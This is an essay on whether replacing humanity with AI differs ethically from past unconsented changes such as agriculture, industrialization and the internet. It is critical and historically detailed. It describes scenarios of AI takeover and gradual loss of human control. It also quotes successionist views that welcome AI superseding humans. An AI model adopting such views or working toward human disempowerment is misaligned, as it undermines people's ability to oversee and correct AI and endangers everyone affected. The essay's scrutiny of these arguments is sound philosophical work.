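# Does replacing humanity with AI differ from earlier technological changes that nobody consented to?

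## What is the argument from earlier changes that nobody agreed to?

AI succession means that AI systems, instead of human beings, live in and direct the future. Most people would call that a disaster, but a growing group of technologists, the successionists, think it would be good, or at least acceptable. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the theme "Worthy Successor" that some of them attended in New York in September 2025. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked what should follow if the torch is not the best carrier. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. The disagreement goes back at least to 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

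Critics such as Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), complain that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Some people answer that nobody agreed to agriculture, industrialization or the internet either, and that hardly anyone now objects to those changes for that reason. This answer is the precedent argument. Stated loosely, it seems to prove far more than it can, so it helps to begin with what succession would be.

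### Four forms of succession

Succession means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so losing a job to a machine does not count. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the expectation that AI will do some or most of the tasks people now do. It uses "extinction doctrine" for the separate expectation that humanity will lose control of superintelligent systems and probably end up extinct or permanently disempowered. Machines could do all the paid work in a country without succeeding its citizens, as long as the citizens still decided what the work was for.

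Public argument often confuses delegating tasks to AI with handing it the power to govern. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humans will and should hand over authority to superintelligent systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed the portrayal. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and complained that people confuse it with more prosaic uses, such as letting an AI drive a car or design a cancer drug.

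Four of the forms that succession could take matter for the question of consent. In the most direct one, AI systems, or people using them, kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists people who want this among the dangers, and suggests that some of them might like the idea of a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans and is free of their flaws.

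Under loss of control, people live on, possibly in comfort, but AI systems make the decisions that shape the world and people cannot regain the power to make them. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes one way this could happen. A company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. Human managers then only slow the business down, so its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If the same thing happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, and people may lose political power too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on who sets humanity's goals. For most of history people have set them, even when they credited them to a god, and the paper warns that an ideology in favour of handing that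 job to AI may soon gain support.

Humanity could die out without violence if people stopped having children, for whatever reason, and the last generation left the world to the machines. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) predicts that displacement, if it happens, would probably come through gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction. That description fits dying out and loss of control about equally well.

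Merger is the hardest form to classify. People gradually take on implants, edited genes or uploaded minds (minds copied onto computers) until the world's inhabitants are more machine than human. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to evolve the species, hope that some version of humanity survives, so they might deny that humans have been replaced. A lot depends on who gets to take part. One biologist at the New York gathering told Vox that AI should work out how to do the merger and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. For everyone else, his merger looks a lot like dying out, or worse.

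Any of the four could come about on purpose or as a by-product. Someone *intends* succession if they act in order to bring it about. They *accept* it if they foresee it as a likely result of what they are doing for other reasons, and carry on. Faggella's symposium was about building an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. A researcher from a major AI company, who sat next to the Vox reporter afterwards, did not go that far. He said that AIs had been trained on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on, and that he was "okay with it" if humans did not survive. In the economy described in *The Silent Consensus*, human primacy can end without anyone aiming for that, because each owner only wants to keep up with competitors. An owner who sees where this leads and continues anyway has accepted succession, while one who never thought about it has neither intended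 nor accepted it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The claim that it is inevitable fits best with accepting it, because people don't have to want something that will happen regardless.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

"Nobody agreed to this" is also ambiguous. It usually refers to actual consent, which people give knowing what they are agreeing to and being able to refuse. For example, a patient signs a consent form after the surgeon explains what the operation involves and what might go wrong. Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, told Dazed that consent has to be specific, informed, freely given and revocable. Consent is also limited in scope. As the Prindle Institute points out, letting a driver use your car for an errand does not authorize every journey.

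Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. A man who sits down in a barber's chair has agreed to a haircut, even if he says nothing. We can safely infer this because everybody knows what sitting there means and because he could have walked past the shop. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI. It argues that the free market is a different form of democracy, in which buyers tell companies what they want, so the public is already steering AI through its choices.

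Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, had answered that claim in October 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and she does not dispute that many of them liked it. But most users know little about these systems' downsides, such as their energy use, and many feel they have no real choice. Samuel herself is on X only because her job as a journalist seems to require it, and she cites a survey in which many young people wished social media had never existed but felt pressure to use it. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) likewise describes people who adopt AI for fear of being left behind. Samuel's most important point here is that even if people consent to a chatbot by using it, they are not consenting to the project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose system that outstrips humans.

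Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if they were asked and well informed. A paramedic who finds a cyclist unconscious in the road treats him without asking, assuming he would say yes. This assumption is legitimate because the cyclist cannot answer. If he is awake and waving the paramedic away, what he would have said in some other condition counts for much less.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* says of AGI, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." The evidence that people wouldn't vote for it is thin, but it supports the critics. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, commissioned by the think tank AI Policy Institute, in which 63 percent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The poll is three years old, covered only one country,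 and asked about superintelligence rather than succession, and a quick answer to a pollster is not the same as a well-informed judgment. Still, few of the people who want to prevent superintelligence would probably be happy for it to replace them.

### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the precedent argument goes like this.

1. Agriculture, industrialization and the internet each remade the way people live, and the people whose lives they remade never gave actual consent.
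2. The lack of actual consent did not, by itself, make those changes wrong.
3. AI succession is like those changes in whatever respects decide whether a change needs consent.
4. So the lack of actual consent does not, by itself, make AI succession wrong.

The conclusion is only that lack of consent is not, on its own, a decisive objection to replacing humanity with AI. Lack of consent could still count against succession, even heavily.

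How strong the argument is depends on the critic's principle. If the critic thinks any change that remakes everyone's life is wrong unless everyone agreed to it, a single acceptable change without agreement refutes that. The internet is probably such a change, and it hardly matters how closely it resembles succession. But the critic may hold a narrower principle, that nobody may end people's lives, or put them permanently under someone else's rule, without their agreement. The internet did neither, so it isn't a counterexample. Against this principle the defender needs premise 3, the claim that succession is like the earlier changes, and nearly all of the difficulty is in defending that claim.

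The modest conclusion does not show that AI succession is permissible, even if every premise is true, because an act can be wrong for many reasons and the argument removes only one. Suppose a town has every right to build a road without asking each resident. The residents' lack of consent is then no decisive objection to the road, but it would still be wrong to bulldoze a house with a family inside. In the same way, killing everyone alive would be a terrible thing to do to them, whatever one concludes about consent. The history of farming doesn't show that succession would be good or that it would wrong nobody, so a successionist who wants the stronger conclusion has to argue for one of those claims directly, as Faggella's torch is meant to do.

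The premises of the precedent argument are about actual consent, so the argument fails if a defender switches to another kind of consent partway through. Townhall claims both that putting technology to a vote would be a disaster and that buyers already vote with their money. Either claim might be right, but together they don't support the precedent argument. If buying something counts as agreeing to the changes it brings, then people agreed to the internet when they bought their modems, and the internet is no longer an example of an acceptable change that nobody agreed to.

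### The argument in print

Townhall was responding to a CBS *60 Minutes* interview in which Anderson Cooper told Amodei that nobody had voted on a change this massive. Amodei said that he couldn't agree more, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. Townhall thinks he conceded too much. It argues that a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing, because fear tends to outweigh everything else, and that most people cannot imagine anything beyond what already exists. The article cites a social media post saying that voters would have kept humanity in mud huts, and the remark often attributed to Henry Ford that customers would have asked for faster horses.

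Samuel took up the same argument in her 2024 article, including the quotation attributed to Ford, though she notes that the attribution is dubious. She sets out to answer the claim that great inventors have good reason not to seek the public's approval, because the public is too ignorant or unimaginative to recognize good innovation. She grants that many great innovations, from the printing press and the telegraph to electricity and the internet, did happen because a few individuals decided on them by fiat.

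She denies that this made fiat appropriate, then or now. Society may have let inventors decide because it trusted technology to solve its problems, or because it believed that great men make history. Or it may have had no way to ask, since nobody could consult large parts of the public before mass communications. This last point is a good but limited reply. Failing to ask was excusable while asking was impossible, but not once it became possible. The reply is therefore stronger for the printing press than for the internet, which spread through countries that already had telephones, opinion polls and general elections.

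Her other reply is that the stakes are different. The inventions on the list did real harm, but none of them threatened to wipe out humanity or make it subservient to a different species. She argues that people have tried to get democratic input and global oversight for the few technologies that do pose such a threat, and cites the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. When the concern is killing or loss of control, these are clearly better precedents than the inventions on the list, but they fall slightly short of proving her point. Governments signed the nonproliferation treaty in 1968, more than two decades after a secret wartime project built the first atomic bombs. The treaties show that states came to think such weapons needed common control, but not that anyone asked the public before building them.

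Samuel is more persuasive on the charge that the public knows too little about AI. She does not want the public to dictate the details of AI policy, and she quotes Daniel Colson, the executive director of the AI Policy Institute, who would ask voters what direction they want society to go in and leave the specifics to policymakers. People can have a view on whether there should be human beings in the future without understanding how a neural network works.

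Townhall is writing about AI as a technology, and Samuel about AGI. Richard Sutton has come closest to making the argument about succession itself. He is a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward) and won the 2024 Turing Award. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about his view that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable and that people should try to think positively about it. Sutton suggested that people can choose whether to regard AIs as humanity's offspring. Patel was not reassured, and replied that Nazis were human too, yet people would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

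Sutton replied that most of humanity doesn't have much influence on what happens anyway, and that most people have no say over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. This differs slightly from the precedent argument, since it concerns power in general and the present as much as the past, but it supports the same conclusion, that people who never had a say lose nothing if they have no say in this. However, Sutton himself complained that the nation states are "out of control", and it is strange to cite a situation he regrets in favour of more of the same. He also offered the consolation that people have much more control over their own lives and families than over the universe, and said they should work towards local goals. That consolation might survive a mild loss of control, but it would not survive people being killed.

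Sutton added that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks things are "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that someone in Russia in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar would have done well to find out which kind was on offer "before signing on the dotted line". His reply seriously weakens the precedent argument, because many of the upheavals that people lived through without agreeing to them were dreadful. A defender who lists only farming, factories and the internet leaves out the ones that went badly. The full list shows that change without consent sometimes turns out well, but it gives no reason to expect that succession will.

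Later in the conversation, Sutton partly agreed with the critics. Patel had proposed that people should give AIs good values, much as parents do with children, without planning the whole future. Sutton suggested adding the principle that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. He did not explain how this fits with succession being inevitable, or whose consent makes a change voluntary. If each person must be free to refuse, most forms of succession are not voluntary, because one person cannot opt out of the end of human control while others go ahead. If a majority may decide for everyone, succession could more easily count as voluntary, but no such vote has been held. Obsolete finds some merit in the case for letting machines take over where they serve people's wishes better, but still sees "a world of difference" between individuals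 handing over specific decisions and a tiny group of technologists making that choice permanently for everyone.

### Three possible answers

A critic can reject premise 3 by arguing that the past cases differ. This is Samuel's main argument. Daily Maverick also makes it, finding no historical precedent for the power of today's technology companies, but its grounds, reach across borders and influence over what people think, concern AI products already in use more than succession. The stronger candidates are that nobody could undo succession, that it would reach everyone quickly, that someone would intend or knowingly accept it, and that the people whose agreement is in question would not be there afterwards. The difference has to be one that the earlier changes really lacked and that bears on whether people's agreement is needed. It may also not apply to every form of succession. A slow merger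 that individuals could join or decline would share few of these features with a massacre.

The critic can instead reject premise 2 and say that the past changes were wrong too. People can be glad to live with the results of a change and still think that those it harmed had a just complaint. Past wrongs don't justify new ones, so on this view the precedents don't support the successionist's case. But the view implies that in almost every large change in human history, somebody was wronged by not being asked, and anyone who finds that absurd will take it as a reason to keep premise 2.

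The remaining answer is that consent was never required for farming or any other change on that scale. The economist Robin Hanson's claim about how people would have voted on past changes gives this some support. This answer fully concedes the modest conclusion, and the dispute moves to what the change would do to people and who had the authority to decide on it. Amodei's case against government by AI rests on such grounds, since he holds that legitimacy and self-determination should never be traded for efficiency, even if the machines governed better. The answer helps successionists less than they might hope, because someone who stops demanding to be asked can still object to being killed.

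## Did anyone consent to agriculture, industrialization or the internet?

The precedent argument starts from the claim that the people whose lives were remade by farming, factories and the internet never actually consented. Critics such as Samuel usually don't dispute this. But "nobody consented" can mean that nobody ever raised the question, that people said no and lost, or that people agreed to small parts of a change that none of them could see as a whole. The second would be a much uglier precedent. To find out which of these happened, it helps to ask who decided on each change, who could refuse it, who was harmed by it, and what people later put right.

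How much these changes harmed the people who lived through them is disputed. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the agricultural and industrial revolutions harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected, even though later generations gained. For further examples, its author asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations in history, and then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people it affected at the time. The author admits that this was a leading question, and that a neutral version had produced a list of benefits. A chatbot's reply to such a question is very weak evidence. Archaeologists and economic historians do have measurements on farming and factories, though, and these support some of the post's claims but not others.

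### Agriculture

Nobody could have put agriculture to a vote, because it began in many places at different times. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, reports that people domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions. The oldest cereals that differ in form from their wild ancestors are about 11,000 to 12,000 years old, and people were probably cultivating wild ones before that. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a collection of research papers, adds that farming and herding arose in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, among very different cultures, so no single cause can explain them all.

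Some of the shift to agriculture may have been unintentional. Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen, but a few plants carry a mutation that keeps the seeds on the stalk. People who harvest by cutting the stalks collect more seed from each of these plants, and if they sow some of it, the next crop contains more of them. After many generations the field is full of wheat that cannot spread without human help, even if nobody set out to breed it. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars have begun to shift towards models in which early domestication was slow and unconscious, though they still disagree about whether people played a conscious part. A family that sowed some of last year's grain was making a choice about next year's food, and it would be odd to call that consent to the cities and taxes that came later.

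People did not have to take up farming completely. *Unfreezing the ice age* (Graeber and Wengrow, 2021), an extract from *The Dawn of Everything*, describes the Nambikwara of Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss wrote about in 1944. The Nambikwara grew crops around hilltop villages in the rainy season and foraged in small bands for the rest of the year.

Their more striking case is Neolithic Britain, where people had taken up farming from continental Europe but stopped growing cereals from around 3300 BC. They went back to hazelnuts as their staple plant food and kept their pigs and cattle. Graeber and Wengrow find no evidence that a new population displaced the farmers or that anyone forced them to abandon their crops. They conclude that it is hard to see this as anything but "a self-conscious decision", and that people across the country had tried cereal farming and collectively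 preferred to live another way. If so, at least some people had a real say over agriculture, because they could try it and drop the part they disliked.

The evidence for a decision is weaker than the evidence that cereals declined. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, date the mainly pastoral period to between 3300 and 1500 BC and connect it with a falling population and a change in climate. A farmer who gives up wheat because wet summers keep ruining the harvest has made a decision of a sort, but he hasn't made it freely. Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, doubts that the decline was general, because plant remains from Scotland suggest that the importance of crops varied from one locality to the next. That variation fits poorly with a single decision by all of Britain but quite well with separate decisions by many communities, which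 would still have given people more control than the phrase "nobody consented" suggests.

The political scientist James C. Scott thinks grain farming later made the early states possible, as Gilman (2018) explains in *Is Government a Protection Racket?*, a review of Scott's book *Against the Grain*. Wheat and barley grow above ground and ripen together at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it, and cart a share to a granary. Rulers lived off this surplus and kept people producing it through forced labour, debt bondage, serfdom and slavery. Scott holds that "much, if not most, of the population of the early states was unfree".

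Gilman, an archaeologist, welcomes the emphasis on class but faults the theory about grain, writing that "Commoners can be caged in many ways." People in the Yoruba kingdom lived mainly on yams and cassava, the Inka state collected much of its tribute in potatoes, and the rulers of Hawaii taxed people who grew taro and sweet potatoes. These are good counterexamples to the claim that states need grain, but they don't show that farmers agreed to be ruled.

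The dates limit Scott's account as evidence about consent to farming. Inference's *Great Scott* puts about four thousand years between the domestication of the main cereals and the first states that lasted. People farmed throughout that time without tax collectors, so coercion by states can't explain why they started. Exit, the ability to stay out of a change while others go through it, was still possible once states existed, and subjects deserted often enough to help bring some states down. But Gilman points out that people outside the states, though perhaps healthier, ran a greater risk of being sold into slavery. Many others could not return to foraging, because farming populations had outgrown what wild food could support, and in much of Europe incoming farmers had largely replaced the foragers.

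Skeletons give some evidence of how farming may have harmed the first farmers' health. Adult height partly reflects food and illness in childhood, and early farmers' bones are often short. However, the farmers who spread into Europe had different ancestors from the foragers, so they might simply have inherited a shorter build. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and had left both ancient DNA and long bones from which height could be estimated. For each person, they compared the height estimated from the bones with the height predicted by a genetic score, based on variants associated with height in modern Europeans.

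Relative to that prediction, people of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than people from before farming (P = 0.040, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time). After further adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and the P value rose to 0.12, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. Only 23 of the skeletons date from before farming, and the genetic score explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height. The study makes a modest loss of height likely but doesn't establish its size.

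*Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review, also finds that most studies since the 1980s confirm that people became shorter with the coming of agriculture, with occasional exceptions. It cites a narrower diet, a higher risk of famine, and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. Shorter bodies may not be purely a sign of ill health, though. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that bodies became smaller in the central Mediterranean while the population grew and women had children at shorter intervals. It suggests that bodies may have put energy into reproduction instead of growth, though even then few would call the change a clear gain for the women.

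The LessWrong post says that agriculture brought "around ten thousand years of greatly worsened health and lifespans". Health and lifespans probably did worsen for many early farmers, but ten thousand years looks exaggerated, at least for Europe. Marciniak and colleagues found that height relative to prediction rose steadily after the Neolithic and was 3.27 cm above the Neolithic level by the Iron Age, though they had only seven Iron Age skeletons, and height is not the same as lifespan. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) covers 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. Still, that is more than two hundred generations, so nobody harmed early on lived to see the harm lessen.

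The claim that nobody consented to agriculture is true of the first farmers only in the weak sense that there was never anything to consent to. They chose when to plant, and some of them could stop. The claim is true in a much stronger sense of the subjects of early states thousands of years later, because their rulers used force to keep them working. Defenders of the precedent argument who cite agriculture usually have the earlier, harmless case in mind.

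### Industrialization in Britain

It is much easier to name the people who decided on industrialization in Britain than the people who began farming. Inventors and mill owners usually needed no permission to install a machine, but Parliament also played a large part. Between the middle of the eighteenth century and the 1830s it passed thousands of enclosure Acts, which divided open fields and commons into private holdings. Landowners petitioned for an Act, and Parliament expected the support of those who owned most of the land, commonly three quarters or more by value, so consent was measured by property and not by the number of people who agreed. A cottager who had always grazed his cow on the common might have no legal right to do so, and he could lose the grazing without compensation.

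Marx believed that enclosure drove workers off the land. Allen (2009) disagrees in *Engels' pause*, noting that the poor law, the system of local relief, paid men to stay in the countryside. If he is right, enclosure explains less about where factory workers came from, though cottagers still lost their grazing.

In 1780 only about 214,000 people in England and Wales, fewer than 3 percent of the population, could vote for members of Parliament. Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of its own until 1832. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions, so workers could not lawfully bargain as a group. They could still petition Parliament. The croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, asked it to enforce old laws against the machines taking their work, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

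The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Many of them did not object to machinery itself. The Nottinghamshire stocking knitters had used knitting frames for generations, and mainly objected to employers who used them to cut pay and make shoddy goods. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, despite Lord Byron's opposition in the House of Lords, and the government sent thousands of troops to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men for crimes connected with the unrest, including the murder of a mill owner and an attack on a mill.

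The Luddites strongly opposed the mechanization of their trade, and the state overruled them by force. They were mostly skilled men and did not speak for everyone. Other people moved to the towns for better wages, and anyone who bought clothes gained from cheaper cloth. Enslaved people in the American South, who by the early nineteenth century grew most of the raw cotton for British mills, had even less power to refuse than the Luddites.

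Economic historians disagree about how much industrialization cost British workers in wages, and the dispute is one of the oldest in their field. Allen calls the first phase of industrialization "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. In the figures Allen uses, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but the real wage (what wages could buy) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

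In Allen's model, the pause results from the new technology itself, which increases the demand for capital such as machines and buildings. This raises profits, and the owners save a large part of them, which pays for more machines. Wages catch up only once enough capital has accumulated. If he is right, the workers of 1820 went without higher wages so that investment could make their grandchildren richer. The benefit was real, but it went to other people, and nobody had asked the workers whether they were willing to make that sacrifice.

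Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was milder. He corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46 percent to 39 percent. He reports that real wages rose 18 percent over the same period, using Allen's own cost-of-living index. He also cites other historians' estimates of 35 and 46.5 percent, but sees no good reason to prefer them. Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than real wages, but he finds that labour's share of national income barely changed because industrial profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents.

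These findings can both be true because prices changed at different rates. Exports such as cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. A weaver's wage could therefore keep pace with the value of what the economy produced and still buy only a little more. The population was also growing so fast that, based on the pattern of earlier centuries, Crafts would have expected real wages to fall by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose slightly.

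The wage figures show that workers on average gained little for two generations, not that most ended up poorer. But that average includes people who lost badly. About 240,000 people wove cotton on handlooms in the 1820s. By 1850 power looms had left work for fewer than 50,000, and the weavers' pay had collapsed long before that.

The post's pessimism is better supported on health. In the 1830s and 1840s, life expectancy at birth in the big provincial towns was about 30, some ten years below the national average. The post says that mortality "shot up" in the middle of the century. That is fair for some fast-growing towns, but national mortality stayed roughly level. A commenter objects that large cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was normal long before factories, so it is unclear how many of these harms were new. The objection has some force for child labour but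 less for the towns, because industrial work drew so many more people into them.

The post's most specific claim about industry, that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840, is wrong. In a speech to Parliament in 1844, Lord Ashley put the number of factory workers at about 420,000 in 1839, little more than 2 percent of the population of Great Britain. Even if his figure left out many ironworks and potteries, including them could not raise the share to a third. The post may have confused factories with industry in general. Manufacturing and mining employed around 40 percent of the workforce by then, but most of those people worked in small workshops, at home or underground.

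But Ashley's figures do support the post's wider complaint. More than half of the factory workers in them were female, and nearly half were under eighteen. Women could not vote for Parliament at all, and a child of nine is too young to consent to industrialization.

Parliament eventually changed how the factories worked. The Factory Act of 1833 banned the employment of children under nine in most textile mills, limited older children's hours and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. An Act of 1847 restricted women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824 and gave them secure legal standing in 1871. It extended the vote to many urban working men in 1867, to many rural ones in 1884, to nearly all men and some women in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. These reforms revised the new way of life without restoring the old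 one, and they did not give the handloom weavers their trade back.

The corrections also came late for those who most needed them. A girl who entered a mill at seven in 1800 was forty when the first of these inspectors arrived, and she almost certainly died before women got the vote. Those who won the reforms had some leverage over their rulers, because the mills could not run without workers and governments feared unrest, but they still took about a century to win equal votes.

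So "nobody consented" is false of the landowners, who petitioned for enclosure and approved it in Parliament. It is true of most other people and, if anything, too mild, because some of those who refused were hanged. A successionist who cites industrialization is citing a change that a small electorate pushed through against organized resistance. The croppers are a strong example for a critic who rejects the second premise of the precedent argument.

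### The internet

Elected governments played a large part in developing the internet. The US Department of Defense paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, which began operating in 1969. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded a larger network for universities and kept most commercial traffic off it. Congress loosened that restriction in 1992, and in 1995 the agency shut down its main network and left the traffic to private companies. CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments, developed the World Wide Web and gave the software away in 1993.

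American voters had therefore chosen the people who approved the network's funding and its opening to business. That is a kind of authorization, much better than any the Luddites had. But Congress had approved a research network, and later a market in connections to it. Nobody in 1992 voted for social media or the decline of local newspapers, and people outside the United States had no vote on what Congress did.

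Individuals could at first choose whether to use the internet. About one American adult in seven was online in 1995 and about half were by 2000, so for several years staying offline was common. It became harder as employers moved job advertisements to the web, banks closed branches, and governments put their forms online. In 2013 Britain introduced its main welfare benefit, Universal Credit, which people would normally claim over the internet, so those who needed it to pay their rent had little practical choice about going online.

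The internet harmed some people in ways that had little to do with their own use of it. Newspapers in the United States lost more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, largely because advertisers left. Children grew up with products that their parents barely understood, although researchers still disagree about how much harm these did. Even so, the internet fits the post's thesis badly. The post calls it an edge case that first empowered individuals and later mostly served large corporations and the global elite.

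The early legal response mostly helped the industry. A 1996 US law shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. Stronger protection for users came about two decades later, when the European Union's privacy regulation took effect in 2018. It lets people see, correct and in some cases delete the data that companies hold on them. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and in December 2025 Australia began to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under sixteen. As with the Factory Acts, governments regulated the new technology without removing it. Unlike the mill girl, though, many of the people affected before these laws were still alive to benefit from them, and most of them could vote.

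The claim that nobody consented is less true of the internet than of agriculture or industrialization. Billions of people chose to go online, many of them eagerly, and elected representatives made some of the main decisions about it. The claim is still accurate if it means that nobody agreed to the world these choices produced.

### Why separate choices add up to less than consent

A defender of technology might argue that individual adoption is consent enough. People who take up a technology one by one spend their own money, see how it works for them, and can often stop. A voter in a referendum knows less about the question and suffers less from a mistaken choice. On this view, adoption is better evidence of what people want than any vote, and the spread of the internet shows that a very large number of people gave it well-informed consent.

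Adoption is good evidence that people prefer using a thing to not using it, given what everyone else is doing, but poor evidence about whether they would choose a world in which everyone uses it. Suppose a village has a hundred households and one shop, which will close unless sixty of them keep buying there. Each household could save £5 a week by driving to a supermarket instead, and each values having the shop nearby at £8 a week. Whatever the others do, one household's choice will almost never decide whether the shop survives, so each does better by driving. They all drive and the shop closes, so every household saves £5 a week but loses something it valued at £8 a week. All of them would have voted to keep the shop, even though none made a mistake or acted under pressure.

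Not every technology is like this. If each household had valued the shop at £3, the same separate choices would have left everyone better off. People make the same choices in both cases, so counting users can't show whether a technology has left them better or worse off. The survey Samuel cites suggests that social media has left many young users worse off.

Separate choices also don't bind people who never made them. Shoppers who bought cheap cotton had no authority to agree, on behalf of a quarter of a million handloom weavers, that the weavers should lose their living. A weaver might have bought the cloth himself because he could no longer afford anything else, but that wouldn't mean he approved of the power loom. Large changes always affect people who had no part in the choices behind them, including children and people not yet born, and adding more customers doesn't mean those people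 have consented.

Consent requires knowing what a change will bring and being able to refuse it, and most people never have both at once. Early adopters can still keep their old way of life, but they often have little idea where the new one leads. People who decide later know much more, but by then the old way of life may be gone, leaving them to choose only between joining the new one and being left out. The first farmers in a valley could have gone back to foraging, while their distant descendants mostly could not, because they had many more people to feed.

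The first premise of the precedent argument holds if it is stated carefully. The people affected by agriculture, industrialization and the internet never gave actual consent to the total result. A defender can say that this is all the argument needs. Nobody has ever agreed to the total result of any large change, so it would be unreasonable to require the builders of AI to get such agreement.

But people had some power over the earlier changes. Some could adopt only part of a change, as the Nambikwara did with farming, or stay out of it for years, as people did with the internet. Those who could do neither, like the first generation of mill workers, at least belonged to a population that later won the power to change the rules. Anyone who cites these changes as precedents for AI succession has to explain which of these powers people would keep. A critic can fairly object that people would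 keep none of them if humans all died or permanently lost control.

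## If people would have refused changes we now welcome, was consent unnecessary?

The economist Robin Hanson makes the strongest form of the precedent argument. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, he claimed that most people have always feared change, and that they would probably have voted against most of the changes the world has seen if they had really understood what was coming. In four decades around futurists and their audiences, he has found that people feel vaguely hopeful about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them very uncomfortable. Usually they tell themselves that it is all science fiction, and the changes go ahead. Hanson concludes that if long-run change has been good on the whole, we owe that partly to people's ignorance of where it was heading. He worries that chatbots have now let the public see too much, and that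 voters may stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

A critic who admits that nobody actually consented to industrialization might still say that people would have agreed if they had known how it would turn out, so it had their hypothetical consent. That reply fails if Hanson is right that they would have refused. And if industrialization was acceptable anyway, then even a well-informed refusal doesn't settle whether a change may go ahead.

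But people who "really understood" a change would also know its gains. In 1800 about a third of British children died before they were five, and today fewer than one in two hundred do. A mother of that time who saw only the mills and the crowded towns might well have voted no. Her answer is much harder to guess if she also knew that almost all her great-great-grandchildren would grow up. Hanson's audiences are reacting to how strange a future looks rather than weighing its gains and losses. He may still be right about many changes, since the croppers understood the machines well and opposed them. But nobody can hold the vote now, so he needs a case in which the public did decide.

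### What voters did about nuclear power

Hanson's main example is nuclear energy. He says about fifty years ago, the public thought it could see a nuclear future unusually clearly and in effect voted against it.

When Americans voted on nuclear power in the 1970s, they mostly supported it. In 1976 Californians rejected by roughly two to one a measure that would have severely restricted nuclear plants, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures. Construction stalled anyway. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules until new plants no longer made economic sense. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry. Public fear probably influenced the regulators, but that is quite different from voters rejecting nuclear power.

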